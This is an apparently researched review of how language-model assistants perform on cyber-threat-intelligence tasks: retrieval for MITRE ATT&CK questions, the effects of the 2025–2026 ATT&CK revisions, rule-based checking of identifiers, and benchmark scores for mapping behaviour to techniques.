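Across the three sets of questions, the retrieved passages supported only about 4% to 15% of what the two OpenAI models wrote. The models mostly answered from memory even when they had the search results, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a good search would add.

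### What newer models know without a search

The newest published CTIBench scores appear to be in Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models without retrieval and averaged five runs of each. GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 on technique extraction at 0.696, followed by GPT-5 Mini at 0.681. GPT-5 scored only 0.578 on that task but led on the multiple-choice questions with 0.819. The tests don't include any of the leading models released since.

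With only 60 extraction questions, a few unusual reports can change the ranking. Scores also depend on whether a model follows the answer format. Yang and colleagues took each answer from the last line of the response, and a security model called DeepHat, which often ignored the instruction to put its answer there, scored 0.004.

A fixed benchmark also becomes less useful for testing retrieval once models have trained on its source reports. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes a successor, AthenaBench, that draws new questions from ATT&CK and a public vulnerability database as they change. AthenaBench also asks models to recommend ATT&CK mitigations for attack scenarios, though GPT models wrote most of these scenarios and people checked them.

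### When the search finds the right page

Unlike RAGIntel's test, two other studies also tested the model by giving it the right text directly. This shows how much a perfect search could help.

*Advancing TTP Analysis* (Fayyazi, Taghdimi and Yang, 2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 could identify the ATT&CK tactics behind 9,532 descriptions of attackers' actions. The model's F1 was 0.60 from memory, 0.68 when a search supplied pages linked to the three most similar descriptions, and 0.95 when it was given the exact ATT&CK page for the description. That page names the tactic, so the last score mainly measures whether the model can read the answer from the page.

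The search retrieved the exact page for 4,115 descriptions, and the model scored 0.88 on those. On the other 5,417 it scored 0.52, which is below the 0.60 it scored from memory on the full set. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the wrong pages distracted the model. That may be right, but those 5,417 descriptions could also be harder, and the researchers don't report a separate memory score for them.

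Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, looked at information that a model is unlikely to have learned. They gave Llama 3 8B 466 true-or-false statements about software vulnerabilities, mainly from 2024:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 59.2% |
| Plain retrieval | 57.6% |
| Hybrid search | 62.5% |
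| Hybrid search that also matches vulnerability numbers | 72.7% |
| Text that the researchers selected and formatted | 82.8% |

Without retrieval the model answered "false" every time, so its score of 59.2% is the share of false statements. Plain retrieval did no better. Most of the improvement came from a simple rule that favoured documents containing the same vulnerability number as the question. On 103 multiple-choice questions about long-established types of software weakness, the model scored 85.4% alone and 92.2% with hybrid search.

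One of the errors that Borah and colleagues report may be a correct answer. The model answered "false" to the statement that a vulnerability affects Firefox for iOS. They count this as wrong and blame the messy formatting of the retrieved record, but the record names Focus for iOS, a separate browser from the same developer.

### Stronger models need a better search

*CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful comparison for ATT&CK, because it includes GPT-5 and uses the same score, F1, throughout. In one task, ten models listed the ATT&CK techniques in a passage from a threat report. They did this from memory, with plain retrieval, and with a search designed for the task. In the designed search, the model splits the passage into single actions and rewrites each in ATT&CK's vocabulary, and the system then searches for each action separately.

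| Model | From memory | Plain retrieval | Designed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 405B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
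| Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Plain retrieval lowered the scores of five models, including the best three, and clearly helped the weakest two. Cheng and colleagues explain that a wrongly retrieved technique often ends up in the model's answer, which lowers precision. The search often goes wrong because reports and ATT&CK use different words. For example, an analyst might write "harvested credentials from memory", while the ATT&CK entry is titled LSASS Memory. Across this task and a similar one on software weaknesses, the right entry ranked 6.5th on average, just outside the five results usually retrieved.

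The designed search raised GPT-5's score seven points above what it scored from memory. Some of that gain may come from splitting up the passage, which could help even without a search, but Cheng and colleagues did not test that separately.

The formula applied earlier to AttackQA also shows why a knowledgeable model gains less. As before, r is the share of questions for which the search succeeds, and a and m are the model's scores with and without the right text. If c is its score from memory, retrieval helps only when

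r × a + (1 − r) × m > c, or r > (c − m) / (a − m)

For GPT-3.5 in the Fayyazi study, with c = 0.60, a = 0.88 and m = 0.52, retrieval helps only if the search succeeds for more than about 22% of questions. For GPT-5, the threshold is about 87%, based on a memory score (c) of 0.83 and two figures from Cheng and colleagues, an m of 0.42 for GPT-5 and an a of 0.89 for the strongest models together. The 87% is only a rough guide, since a and m come from 100 questions across several tasks and c comes from one task. Still, a search that was good enough to help GPT-3.5 could make GPT-5 worse.

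Models haven't always memorised public information. In another CTIConnect task, models had to match an entry in CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, to the corresponding ATT&CK technique. The ten models averaged 0.06 from memory, 0.69 with plain retrieval and 0.98 with a designed search. In the MITRE-SAGE test, too, GPT-4.1 did little better than guessing on links between catalogue entries until it could query a database. Retrieval seems to help most with obscure links like these and with content newer than the model.

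### Reasons to retrieve at equal accuracy

Schuurman argues in *RAG-ATT&CK*, a 2025 thesis at the University of Twente, that even if the scores were equal, retrieval would let an analyst check an answer by opening its source. This argument holds only if the answer came from that source. In RAGIntel's case, links to the three passages would have left most of the answer unsupported.

Schuurman also points out that a developer can add a new technique to the database without retraining the model. The results on vulnerabilities from 2024 support this, provided the search can find the new entry.

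A third advantage is that an organisation can limit the assistant to documents it trusts. None of these studies measured that benefit, and anyone who can add a false document to the database can influence the answers. Alhuzali notes that using only ATT&CK reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Retrieval can also make a small model more useful, which matters to a SOC that wants to keep incident data on its own computers. Cheng and colleagues found that weak models with a designed search nearly matched strong models with plain retrieval.

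### More parts that can fail

Each step of a retrieval system can lose or distort information, and Schuurman's experiments give several examples. The task was to label 5,089 sentences from threat reports with any of 50 ATT&CK techniques that applied. Scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 of each technique so that rare techniques count as much as common ones.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.27% without retrieval and 19.47% with it. But the prompt without retrieval listed only the 50 identifiers, while the retrieval prompt gave ten identifiers with their names. Without retrieval, the model often matched codes to the wrong techniques, for example treating T1190 (Exploit Public-Facing Application) as Automated Collection. Some of the gain may come from the names, and a prompt with all 50 names might have produced that part of the gain without retrieval.

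Adding a reranker lowered the share of correct techniques among the top ten search results from 80.28% to 74.59%. Cheng and colleagues found a small improvement with a different reranker, so a SOC would have to test reranking on its own material.

Longer passages could also lower the score. In a version of the system with a better embedding model, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.84% when it received only identifiers and names, but 6.76% when it received the full ATT&CK descriptions. With the full descriptions, it named only 1,418 techniques across the data set, and 872 of those were not among the 50 allowed.

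The better embedding model raised the share of correct techniques in the top ten from 80.28% to 86.05%, so a test of search alone would have favored it. But the final score fell from 19.47% to 16.84% because the language model output about 12,000 more techniques, many of them wrong.

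## The ATT&CK revisions of 2025 and 2026

An assistant can also make mistakes because its training data or search index holds an old version of ATT&CK. MITRE published three major versions between October 2025 and October 2026. Comparing them shows what an assistant with older data would now get wrong.

### What changed in each version

Version 18 came out on 28 October 2025 and mainly changed the advice on detection. MITRE replaced the short note on how to spot each technique with detection strategies, such as the one for LSASS Memory, and analytics, which describe what to look for on one platform such as Windows or Linux. Version 18 had 691 strategies and 1,739 analytics in the enterprise domain. An assistant loaded with version 17 has only the old notes. Version 18 also added techniques for attacks on cloud databases and on the systems companies use to build software, as Kovacs (2025)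 reported in *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*.

Version 19, released on 28 April 2026, changed many more identifiers. MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding from security tools, and Defense Impairment, which covers breaking them. MITRE also introduced sub-techniques in the industrial-control domain, where it revoked nine existing techniques and made them sub-techniques. For example, Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials now come under a new technique called Insecure Credentials.

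This is hard to see from the totals. The enterprise domain had 475 sub-techniques in both version 18 and version 19, although MITRE had revoked more than a dozen of the old ones.

*MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a guide from the SOC software vendor D3 Security, lists two further additions in version 19, both about attackers' use of AI. Query Public AI Services (T1682) covers using these services to research targets. Generate Content (T1683) covers creating material such as fake documents and voices, with or without AI.

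Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. MITRE added more AI-related techniques and new campaigns, including attacks on US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. It also increased the number of industrial-control analytics from 96 to 302. MITRE revoked no enterprise techniques, so an assistant built on version 19 would mostly give valid identifiers but would lack the new entries.

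### Revocation, deprecation and version change

MITRE revokes an entry when a different entry replaces it. The old identifier is no longer valid, but the data still links it to its replacement. An outdated assistant keeps giving the old identifier and may also place the behaviour under its old parent. For example, Disable Windows Event Logging was T1562.002 under Impair Defenses and is now T1685.001 under Disable or Modify Tools, with a slightly different name.

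MITRE deprecates an entry when it takes it out of use without a replacement. In version 18 it deprecated data sources, the entries for the kinds of log data that defenders can collect. An assistant built on version 17 may refer an analyst to one of these, even though the catalogue has no direct successor for it. MITRE can also reverse a deprecation, as it did in version 20 when it restored a mobile technique, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, last seen in version 11. An assistant with a version 19 index would still treat that technique as deprecated.

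In a version change, MITRE alters an entry's content but keeps its identifier, so an outdated assistant can give the right identifier with the wrong name. For example, MITRE renamed T1211 from Exploitation for Defense Evasion to Exploitation for Stealth in ATT&CK version 19. Each entry has its own version number, which MITRE raises from 1.0 to 2.0 for a major change or from 1.0 to 1.1 for a minor one. Corrections to typos and links don't change the number.

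An assistant with an outdated copy of ATT&CK will omit entries and links that MITRE has added since. For example, it will leave out a group newly linked to a technique, and nothing in its answer will look wrong.

### What happened to T1562.001

Attackers often switch off antivirus software before doing anything it might catch. In ATT&CK version 18, MITRE listed this as T1562.001, Disable or Modify Tools, a sub-technique of *Impair Defenses*.

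The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* compares version 18 with version 19. The Center is a part of MITRE that does research with companies. Its changelog marks T1562.001 as revoked and gives the replacement as T1685, also called Disable or Modify Tools. MITRE merged three old entries into T1685, and it split up or moved others:

| Entry in version 18 | Replacement in version 19 | What MITRE did |
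|---|---|---|
| T1562, Impair Defenses | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools | Merged |
| T1562.001, Disable or Modify Tools | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools | Merged |
| T1562.006, Indicator Blocking | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools | Merged |
| T1562.002, Disable Windows Event Logging | T1685.001, Disable or Modify Windows Event Log | Moved to a new parent |
| T1562.004, Disable or Modify System Firewall | T1686, Disable or Modify System Firewall | Made a full technique |
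| Impersonation | T1684.001, Impersonation | Made a sub-technique of Social Engineering |

The changelog has 17 enterprise revocations in all, each with a replacement.

Suppose an analyst finds that someone has stopped the antivirus on a server, and asks an assistant which technique this is, who uses it and how to prevent it. The table compares the answers of an assistant that reads the version 18 entry correctly with the current entry, MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026).

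| | From version 18 | Current entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | T1562.001 | T1685 |
| Parent | T1562, Impair Defenses | None |
| Tactic | Defense Evasion (TA0005) | Defense Impairment (TA0112) |
| Groups listed | 30 | 33 |
| Mitigations listed | 5 | 7 |
| Version of the entry | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The old answer would still describe the behaviour correctly, but its list of groups would be wrong. The current entry adds APT5, APT41, MirrorFace and Salt Typhoon and drops Ember Bear, which version 18 listed for disabling Microsoft Defender. MITRE does not explain the removal on either page. The two extra mitigations are removing old versions of tools and automatically restarting log forwarding at intervals.

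The tactic matters most if a SOC's software uses it to choose a response. D3 Security advises analysts to investigate a Stealth alert further before they conclude it is malicious, but to contain a Defense Impairment alert at once and check the damaged security tool. MITRE reused the identifier TA0005 for Stealth. If the assistant labels the stopped antivirus TA0005, software built for version 19 will treat it as Stealth and may send it for further investigation instead of immediate containment.

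A model answering from memory is harder to predict than one reading an index, but it would probably give T1562.001, because years of published reports use that identifier. Even a model trained after April 2026 has probably seen the old identifier far more often than the new one.

Searching the web does not reliably fix this either. In a post written before the release, Hive Security listed T1562.001 under an upcoming tactic called Impair Defenses. MITRE instead named the tactic Defense Impairment and revoked the identifier. An assistant that found this post would have a source about version 19 that is wrong on both points.

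### Re-indexing

The most direct fix is to rebuild the search index from MITRE's structured data after each release. MITRE also publishes a machine-readable changelog, and for version 19 it published a spreadsheet showing what happened to each technique in the old Defense Evasion tactic.

Revoked entries stay in the new data with their full descriptions, so a developer has to handle them when loading it. If the loader doesn't check the field that marks them as revoked, the index will hold both T1562.001 and T1685. Their names are identical and their descriptions overlap, so a similarity search could return either one.

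The dead entry for T1562.001 also lists the wrong tactic. In version 19, MITRE changed the entry's tactic field from Defense Evasion to Stealth, but the replacement technique belongs to Defense Impairment. An assistant reading the dead entry from the newest data would therefore report that stopping the antivirus is a Stealth technique, which is wrong under both version 18 and the current version.

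Summary documents, such as Krishna's lists of every technique a group uses, need rebuilding at the same time. Re-indexing doesn't change what a model has memorised, so Krishna's tuned Llama and RAGIntel's models, which often answered from memory, could keep giving old identifiers even after the index is updated.

Rebuilding twice a year would also miss some changes. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026) is part of version 19.2, which came out between that year's two main releases.

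### Checking identifiers by rule

A short program can check an assistant's answer before the analyst reads it, with no language model involved:

1. The program finds everything in the answer that has the form of an ATT&CK identifier, such as a T followed by four digits.
2. It looks up each one in the current catalogue.
3. If the identifier is missing, the model may have fabricated it, or the program's own copy may be old.
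4. If MITRE has revoked the entry, the program follows the link to the replacement and shows both.
5. If MITRE has deprecated the entry, the program warns the analyst.
6. If the entry is active, the program compares its current name with the name in the answer.

Elastic, whose software runs detection rules and raises alerts, does something similar for the rules its customers write. According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, the software shows a warning next to the outdated identifier in any rule that points to a revoked technique or to Defense Evasion in its old sense. Customers then correct the rule by hand.

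Elastic had to treat the tactic as a special case because TA0005 still exists, and checking only whether an identifier is in the catalogue would not detect the change. Old alerts keep their original labels, so a search for TA0005 can return both Defense Evasion alerts from before the change and Stealth alerts from after it.

The next table shows how far a check of this kind gets with the errors above.

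| Error in the answer | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Gives T1562.001 for a stopped antivirus | Yes, and it can supply T1685 |
| Cites a deprecated data source | Yes, if the check covers data sources, but it has no replacement to supply |
| Gives T1211 its old name | Only if it compares names |
| Labels a stopped antivirus TA0005 | Only if the answer also includes the old tactic name |
| Leaves out MirrorFace | No |
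| Includes Ember Bear among the groups | No |
| Gives a valid identifier for the wrong behaviour | No |

Even a successful replacement may need a person's judgement. The link from T1562.004 leads to T1686, Disable or Modify System Firewall. But version 19 also has a new sub-technique for the Windows firewall, T1686.003. If the attacker changed a Windows firewall, T1686.003 is the better match, and the program can't select it from the old identifier alone.

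T1211 has a similar problem. It once covered any exploit of a software flaw to get past defences. Version 19 keeps T1211 for exploits that help an attacker hide and adds T1687, Exploitation for Defense Impairment, for those that break a defence. An old answer of T1211 passes every check if the model leaves out the name, but it may now be wrong, so someone has to look at what the attacker did to choose the right technique.

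### Recording the version

An assistant can print with each answer the version of ATT&CK it uses, for instance "ATT&CK 18.1". This doesn't correct outdated answers, but an analyst who sees it in December 2026 knows that two major versions have come out since. MITRE's *Version History* links to preserved copies of the older websites, so the analyst can open the entry as it appeared in that version.

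The version number has to be the one for the whole catalogue. T1562.001 was at version 1.7 when MITRE revoked it, and its replacement started at 1.0, so the entries' own version numbers would make the replacement look older.

The version label can also mislead when an answer comes from the model's memory, because the label describes the index. An assistant with a version 20 index could print "ATT&CK 20.0" above an identifier that is no longer valid. A developer can reduce this risk by showing the version only next to statements taken from a retrieved entry and running the identifier check on the rest.

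### ATT&CK Sync

Teams also keep their own documents that refer to ATT&CK, such as lists of which security measures cover which techniques. Bergeron and Robbins (2025) explain in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that resources like these usually stay tied to the ATT&CK version that was current when someone built them.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense offers a website called ATT&CK Sync, which gives a detailed list of the differences between the version a user has and the version they want. The Center has also built it into its Mappings Editor, where a user uploads a file linking security measures to techniques. The editor flags each link whose technique has changed, and can show changes to the technique's identifier, name, description and mitigations.

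An assistant's developer can use this to quickly find summary documents, test questions and stored answers that need attention after a release, but a person still has to decide what each flagged item should become. The editor's four kinds of change also leave out the groups that use a technique, so the addition of MirrorFace under T1685 would not appear there.

### What a current copy still lacks

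Even with an up-to-date index, an assistant depends on how fast MITRE adds new material. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Software : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* includes LAMEHUG, malware linked to APT28 that queries a language model during an attack to generate its commands. Ukraine's national incident-response team identified it in July 2025. MITRE left it out of version 18 that October and added it in April 2026, nine months after the discovery.

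Some gaps are much longer. The same changelog adds DOWNIISSA, a program that MirrorFace uses to download other malware. The entry's source is a public report from October 2022, so an assistant limited to ATT&CK would have had no information on DOWNIISSA for three and a half years, even with an up-to-date index.

### Measuring the problem

The changelogs show which answers are out of date, but not how often models give them. The F1 scores reported by Cheng and colleagues and by Schuurman don't show how often either, because F1 counts a revoked identifier the same as any other wrong identifier.

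An old benchmark can reward outdated knowledge. CTIBench dates from 2024, so wherever one of its reference answers is T1562.001, a model that gives the current ID, T1685, loses marks. AthenaBench avoids some of this problem because its questions change with the catalogue.

A SOC could test its assistant with the 17 enterprise revocations in version 19. For each one, a tester would describe the behaviour in plain words, without the name or identifier, and ask for the ATT&CK technique. The tester would run the questions with and without retrieval, and count the current, revoked and unrelated identifiers in each set of answers. Seventeen questions are too few for a precise error rate, but they would reveal an assistant that still gives T1562.001 every time.

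## Matching observed behaviour to ATT&CK techniques

Matching a behaviour to its technique, or technique mapping, is harder than looking up a fact because the analyst has no name or identifier to search for. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 people who produce threat intelligence at five organisations. Ten said matching events to techniques was a recurring problem, and 13 thought AI could help.

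Matching is difficult partly because a report and an ATT&CK definition can describe the same behaviour in different words. *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report saying that malware writes itself to the Windows "Run" registry key to survive a reboot. The matching technique is Boot or Logon Autostart Execution (T1547), but MITRE's definition uses almost none of those words. The action also fits Modify Registry (T1112). An analyst might choose T1547 because it explains the attacker's purpose, or record both.

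Some techniques differ only in a detail that the evidence may not show. For example, Develop Capabilities (T1587) covers attackers who build their own tools, and Obtain Capabilities (T1588) covers those who get tools from someone else. A log of the tool running is consistent with either technique.

Other clues mean something only in combination. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a report on the njRAT malware that mentions a domain name and port 1177. These details are evidence of Non-Standard Port (T1571) only if the reader realises that the malware communicates with its operator through that port. A model asked to list the report's techniques missed this technique.

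### Techniques in sandbox reports

Vasan and colleagues tested mapping raw evidence from sandbox reports to ATT&CK techniques. A sandbox is an isolated computer on which researchers run malware and record everything that happens. The report can list thousands of events, most of them ordinary operating system activity.

The researchers ran 49 malware samples from different families in a security vendor's sandbox, which produced a report on each. They used four reports to adjust their prompts and kept 45 for the test. Two analysts labelled the reports independently, starting from the vendor's automatic annotations, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, an open model that an organisation can run on its own computers. The researchers ran each model three times on each report, without giving it a list of techniques to choose from,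 and kept only the answers that appeared in at least two runs.

For comparison, they ran Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, on the same reports. Security specialists maintain the rules and tag each one with the ATT&CK techniques it detects. Sigma had rules for 61 of the 62 techniques in the test.

The analysts had found 254 techniques across the 45 reports. The precision and recall below follow from the published counts.

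| Method | Right | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 when the sub-technique must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma rules | 37 | 160 | 217 | 19% | 15% | 0.16 | Not scored |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 227 | 161 | 27 | 59% | 89% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 102 | 53 | 66% | 79% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| GLM 5.2 | 186 | 74 | 68 | 72% | 73% | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Sigma would probably do better in an ordinary SOC. Its rules are written for Windows event logs, so the researchers had to convert each sandbox report into that format. In addition, almost half of the applicable rules look for suspicious program launches and command lines, and malware that calls the operating system directly produces few of either.

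The three models have nearly the same F1 but make different mistakes. The average report had between five and six labelled techniques. Claude Opus 4.8 missed about one technique in every two reports and added three or four wrong ones to each. GLM 5.2 missed one or two per report and added about as many wrong ones. An analyst using Claude Opus 4.8 would spend more time rejecting wrong suggestions, and one using GLM 5.2 would overlook more of what the malware did.

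When a model named the right parent technique, it usually named the right sub-technique too, so requiring the sub-technique lowered each model's F1 by only four to six points. The models had more trouble judging whether a report contained evidence of a technique at all. Every model missed the same ten techniques in some reports that showed them and named them in others that did not. All three models missed Masquerading (T1036), in which an attacker gives a malicious file a legitimate-looking name or location, though the analysts had labelled it in 21 reports.

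### Indicators in the same reports

In a second test, the models had to list the malware's indicators of compromise, such as the files and registry keys it had created and the network addresses it had contacted. The analysts had labelled 1,472 indicators. Vasan and colleagues compared the models with two simple rules, one that lists everything in the report and one that lists only what the malware created or changed.

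| Method | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List everything | 1,472 | 15,019 | 9% | 100% |
| List what the malware created or changed | 1,472 | 2,115 | 41% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 78% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 71% | 25% |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 51% | 31% |

The models that found most of the techniques missed at least two thirds of the indicators. One likely reason is that a single trace can be enough to identify a technique, while listing all the indicators requires finding every trace. An average report had about 33 labelled indicators, many of them nearly identical file paths from one behaviour, and a model typically returned about ten.

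The models also tended to pick values that looked malicious and pass over ordinary-looking ones, such as files that the malware had changed inside a legitimate program's folder. This could also explain why they missed Masquerading, a technique attackers use to make a file look ordinary.

Vasan and colleagues judge this test by precision, because organisations use shared indicators as blocklists and a harmless file on the list causes false alarms for everyone who uses it. The models do better on precision, but the rule that lists what the malware created or changed has a higher F1 score (0.58, against 0.37 to 0.39 for the models). An analyst cleaning one infected computer may care more about completeness, and for that job the rule's longer list is the safer place to start.

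### Techniques in written reports

In four studies from 2026, the best F1 scores for mapping published reports to ATT&CK techniques ranged from 0.31 to 0.87, even though the report writers had already picked out the attacker's actions.

*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven open models match single sentences to ATT&CK techniques, using 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. Of these, 795 showed no technique and 515 showed two or more. The prompt listed all 211 techniques, as CTIBench's does. Without retrieval, DeepSeek-V2.5 had the best F1, at 0.22. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not significantly change the scores, but larger models generally did better.

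Retrieval helped more. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.32 when it received the five most relevant ATT&CK passages with each sentence, mostly because it found more of the right techniques. Ryan and colleagues caution that they compared this result with a different model's best score, but the gain doesn't seem to come from the change of model, since the same Llama model reached at most 0.21 without retrieval.

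Some errors came from reacting to a single word. When one sentence said that an attacker had "staged" ransomware on several computers, a model answered Data Staged, a technique in which attackers gather data before stealing it. The right answer was Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105), which covers bringing tools into a network.

Different organisations often report on different parts of the same attack. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 mapping methods on 90 reports about the SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j campaigns, pooling the techniques each method found across all the reports on a campaign. The best F1 was 0.79 for SolarWinds and 0.55 for XZ Utils.

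They credit pooling with raising the median F1 of the eight methods based on language models from 0.48 to 0.60. But the single-report scores come from an earlier study that used different reports, which may account for some of the rise. The median F1 of the 15 methods based on trained classifiers fell from 0.59 to 0.42 on the campaigns.

Most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports. The researchers added the most informative reports first, which they could identify only because they had the right answers. An analyst without the answers would probably need more reports.

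Mapping errors also affect the advice based on the mapping. Haque and colleagues linked each technique to the security controls that protect against it. The best method missed only about 10% of the techniques, but this left out about 23% of the controls. Many mistakes involved techniques with similar descriptions. For SolarWinds, five of the 15 wrong techniques that the best method gave had descriptions close to that of a correct one.

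**Checking each technique against the text.** CTI2TTP splits the work into four steps:

1. A language model lists each attacker action in the report as a short, separate statement.
2. An ordinary program finds the passage, at most five sentences long, whose wording best matches each action.
3. The model proposes five possible techniques for the action.
4. The model compares each proposal with the passage and with MITRE's description, then gives it a score from 0 to 1. The system keeps proposals that score 0.7 or more.

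Cheng and colleagues tested CTI2TTP on 150 reports that cover 125 techniques, without sub-techniques. With GPT-4o, it reached an F1 of 0.87. The same model scored 0.58 when it reasoned step by step through the whole report in a single pass.

Removing the fourth step lowered F1 the most, by 23 points, because the system then kept many wrong proposals. Removing the first step lowered recall from 95.5% to 76.3%. In another comparison, GPT-4o checked its own answers against the whole report and scored only 0.59. The benefit therefore seems to depend on breaking the report into small claims before checking them. Vasan and colleagues recommend the same approach for sandbox reports but have not yet tested it.

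GPT-4o improved by 29 points with the system, but four other models improved by only 6 to 13, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse by 6. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much newer than GPT-4o, reached only 0.71. The prompts or the 0.7 cut-off may happen to suit GPT-4o. When the researchers raised the cut-off to 0.85 for Gemini, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.71, slightly above its score without the system.

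Each report took about 92 seconds and cost $0.23 with GPT-4o, compared with 6 seconds and $0.01 for the single prompt. The extra time and money are small for a published report, which would take an analyst more than 92 seconds to read.

MEVINCE also checks each technique against evidence, to separate what happened from what could happen. For every observation in a report, a language model records the action, its object, its goal and the mechanism. For the Run key, these might be "modify", "registry key", "persistence" and "start-up through the Run key". MEVINCE describes each ATT&CK technique in the same terms and uses these descriptions to find candidate techniques for each observation.

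The model also records whether the report describes a behaviour as having occurred, as a capability of the malware, or only as something defenders should watch for. Fixed rules then reject techniques without enough support. For a report on the Medusa malware, for example, the rules rejected the model's choice of Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048) because the passage it cited mentioned stolen data but not how the attacker had sent it out.

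She and her colleagues tested MEVINCE with GPT-4o on 55 malware reports. Its F1 score was 0.31 for exact technique identifiers and 0.39 when matching the parent technique was enough. Ordinary retrieval with the same model scored 0.25 on exact identifiers, and a plain prompt scored 0.19.

Better search seems to have contributed more than the final check. With 50 candidate techniques per report, the search by action, object, goal and mechanism found 47.9% of the right ones, compared with 31.6% for keyword search. The final check raised F1 only from 0.306 to 0.310. Examples from other labelled reports raised it to 0.316.

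### Why the scores differ so much

The next table shows how differently the four studies defined a right answer.

| Study | Unit scored | Level of detail | Who supplied the labels | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | One sentence | Techniques only | Two of the researchers | 0.32 |
| Haque and colleagues | All reports on a campaign | Techniques only | An earlier research dataset | 0.79 |
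| Cheng and colleagues (CTI2TTP) | One report | Techniques only | Pairs of experts, with a third to settle disputes | 0.87 |
| She and colleagues (MEVINCE) | One report | Exact identifiers | ATT&CK's own links | 0.31 |

CTI2TTP and MEVINCE both used GPT-4o, and both also tested it with a plain prompt to list a report's techniques. Without sub-techniques, it scored 0.44 on the CTI2TTP reports and 0.27 on the MEVINCE reports. The prompts were not identical, but much of that difference probably comes from the reports and their labels. CTI2TTP's score of 0.87 against MEVINCE's 0.31 therefore can't show that CTI2TTP is the better system.

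MEVINCE's labels are especially strict. They come from ATT&CK's software entries, where MITRE cites a report as the source for linking a piece of malware to a technique. A model loses marks if it finds a technique that the report describes but MITRE did not record. The researchers note that these labels may omit behaviours.

### How far experts agree

A model's score depends on labels that people chose, and experts often disagree about them. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two people would get by chance:

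κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two analysts each decide which of 100 sentences show Process Injection. Each marks ten sentences, and seven of these are the same. They agree on those seven and on the 87 that neither marked, so p_o is 0.94. They would agree on 82% by chance, so p_e is 0.82 and κ is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. This is conventionally considered substantial agreement, yet each analyst would reject three of the other's ten labels.

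The published figures are close to this. Ryan and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.68, with 49 of their 114 techniques below 0.7. They reached that average only after going back over 981 sentences where agreement had been low. They double-checked only about a tenth of the data, so most sentences were judged by one person.

Cheng and colleagues report 0.76 for the CTI2TTP reports. Their annotators had passed a qualification test and had a 20-page guide. When the researchers treated one annotator's labels as the answer key and scored the other's against it, the F1 was 0.81. They found three common causes of disagreement:

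- A sentence described two actions, and the annotators differed on which was the main one.
- A sentence described an effect, such as malware surviving a restart, but not the method.
- A sentence made the attacker's tactic clear but not the technique. Some annotators chose the likeliest technique and others left the sentence blank.

Annotators also found many errors in older data. Cheng and colleagues had three experts review 21 reports from TRAM, a widely used set of labelled reports from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The experts removed labels from sentences that described only background or generic system activity, and added labels where the original annotators had missed a technique described in unfamiliar words.

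CTI2TTP's score of 0.87 doesn't show that it maps techniques better than the human annotators, whose agreement with each other was 0.81. The researchers calculated the human figure sentence by sentence and the system's figure for whole reports, where a technique missed in one sentence can still be found in another. The system's answer key also includes a third expert's rulings on the disputed cases. A perfect score would require the system to match all of those rulings, including some that another qualified expert would have decided differently.

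In one case, the answer key labels a passage about running malicious code through a Windows function as Process Injection. CTI2TTP rejected the label because the passage does not mention the code entering another process. This counts as an error in the score, although an analyst who followed MITRE's definition strictly might agree with the system.

A model trained on one team's labels can learn that team's labelling habits. *Constructing Multi-Label Hierarchical Classification Models for MITRE ATT&CK Text Tagging* (Crossman, Dodd and colleagues at JPMorganChase, 2026) describes a simple classifier trained on 80% of 14,405 sentences, each labelled with a single tactic. The classifier chose the right tactic for 82% of the remaining sentences, while GPT-4o, given only the names of the tactics, was right for 59%. The classifier may be better at recognising tactics, or it may have learned how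 the bank's specialists decide when a sentence fits more than one tactic.

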